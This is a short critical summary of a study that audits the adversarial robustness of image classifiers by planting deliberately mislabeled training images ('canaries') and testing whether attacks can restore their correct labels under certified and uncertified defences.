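Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, apply the check to images chosen to be difficult. They pick training images that seem close to the decision boundary and give each the label of its strongest rival class. They then train the network with these mislabeled images, called canaries, in place of the originals. If the network learns the wrong label, they search for a small change to the image that restores the right one.

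When 1% of CIFAR-10's training images were mislabeled as canaries, the mean certified radius under smoothing was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. For CROWN-IBP, in ℓ∞, it was 0.009 for canaries and 0.046 for ordinary images. The canaries' small radii are unsurprising, because similar images with the correct label surround each canary, and they do not make the certificates false. No attack restored the right label inside a certified radius.

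Jung and Szyller also tested defences that give no certificates. Under standard adversarial training at 8/255, attacks restored the right label on 91% of the learned canaries and succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. Jung and Szyller interpret the gap as evidence of weaknesses that average scores don't reveal. But attacking a canary pushes it towards its correct class, which the rest of the training data supports, so the 91% is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool the network on a correctly labelled image.

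The audit of certified defences was also small. The smoothed network had learned the wrong label for only 234 canaries, and the CROWN-IBP network for only 164. Even with no successes in these samples, the attacks could have a true success rate of about 1% to 2% on such images.
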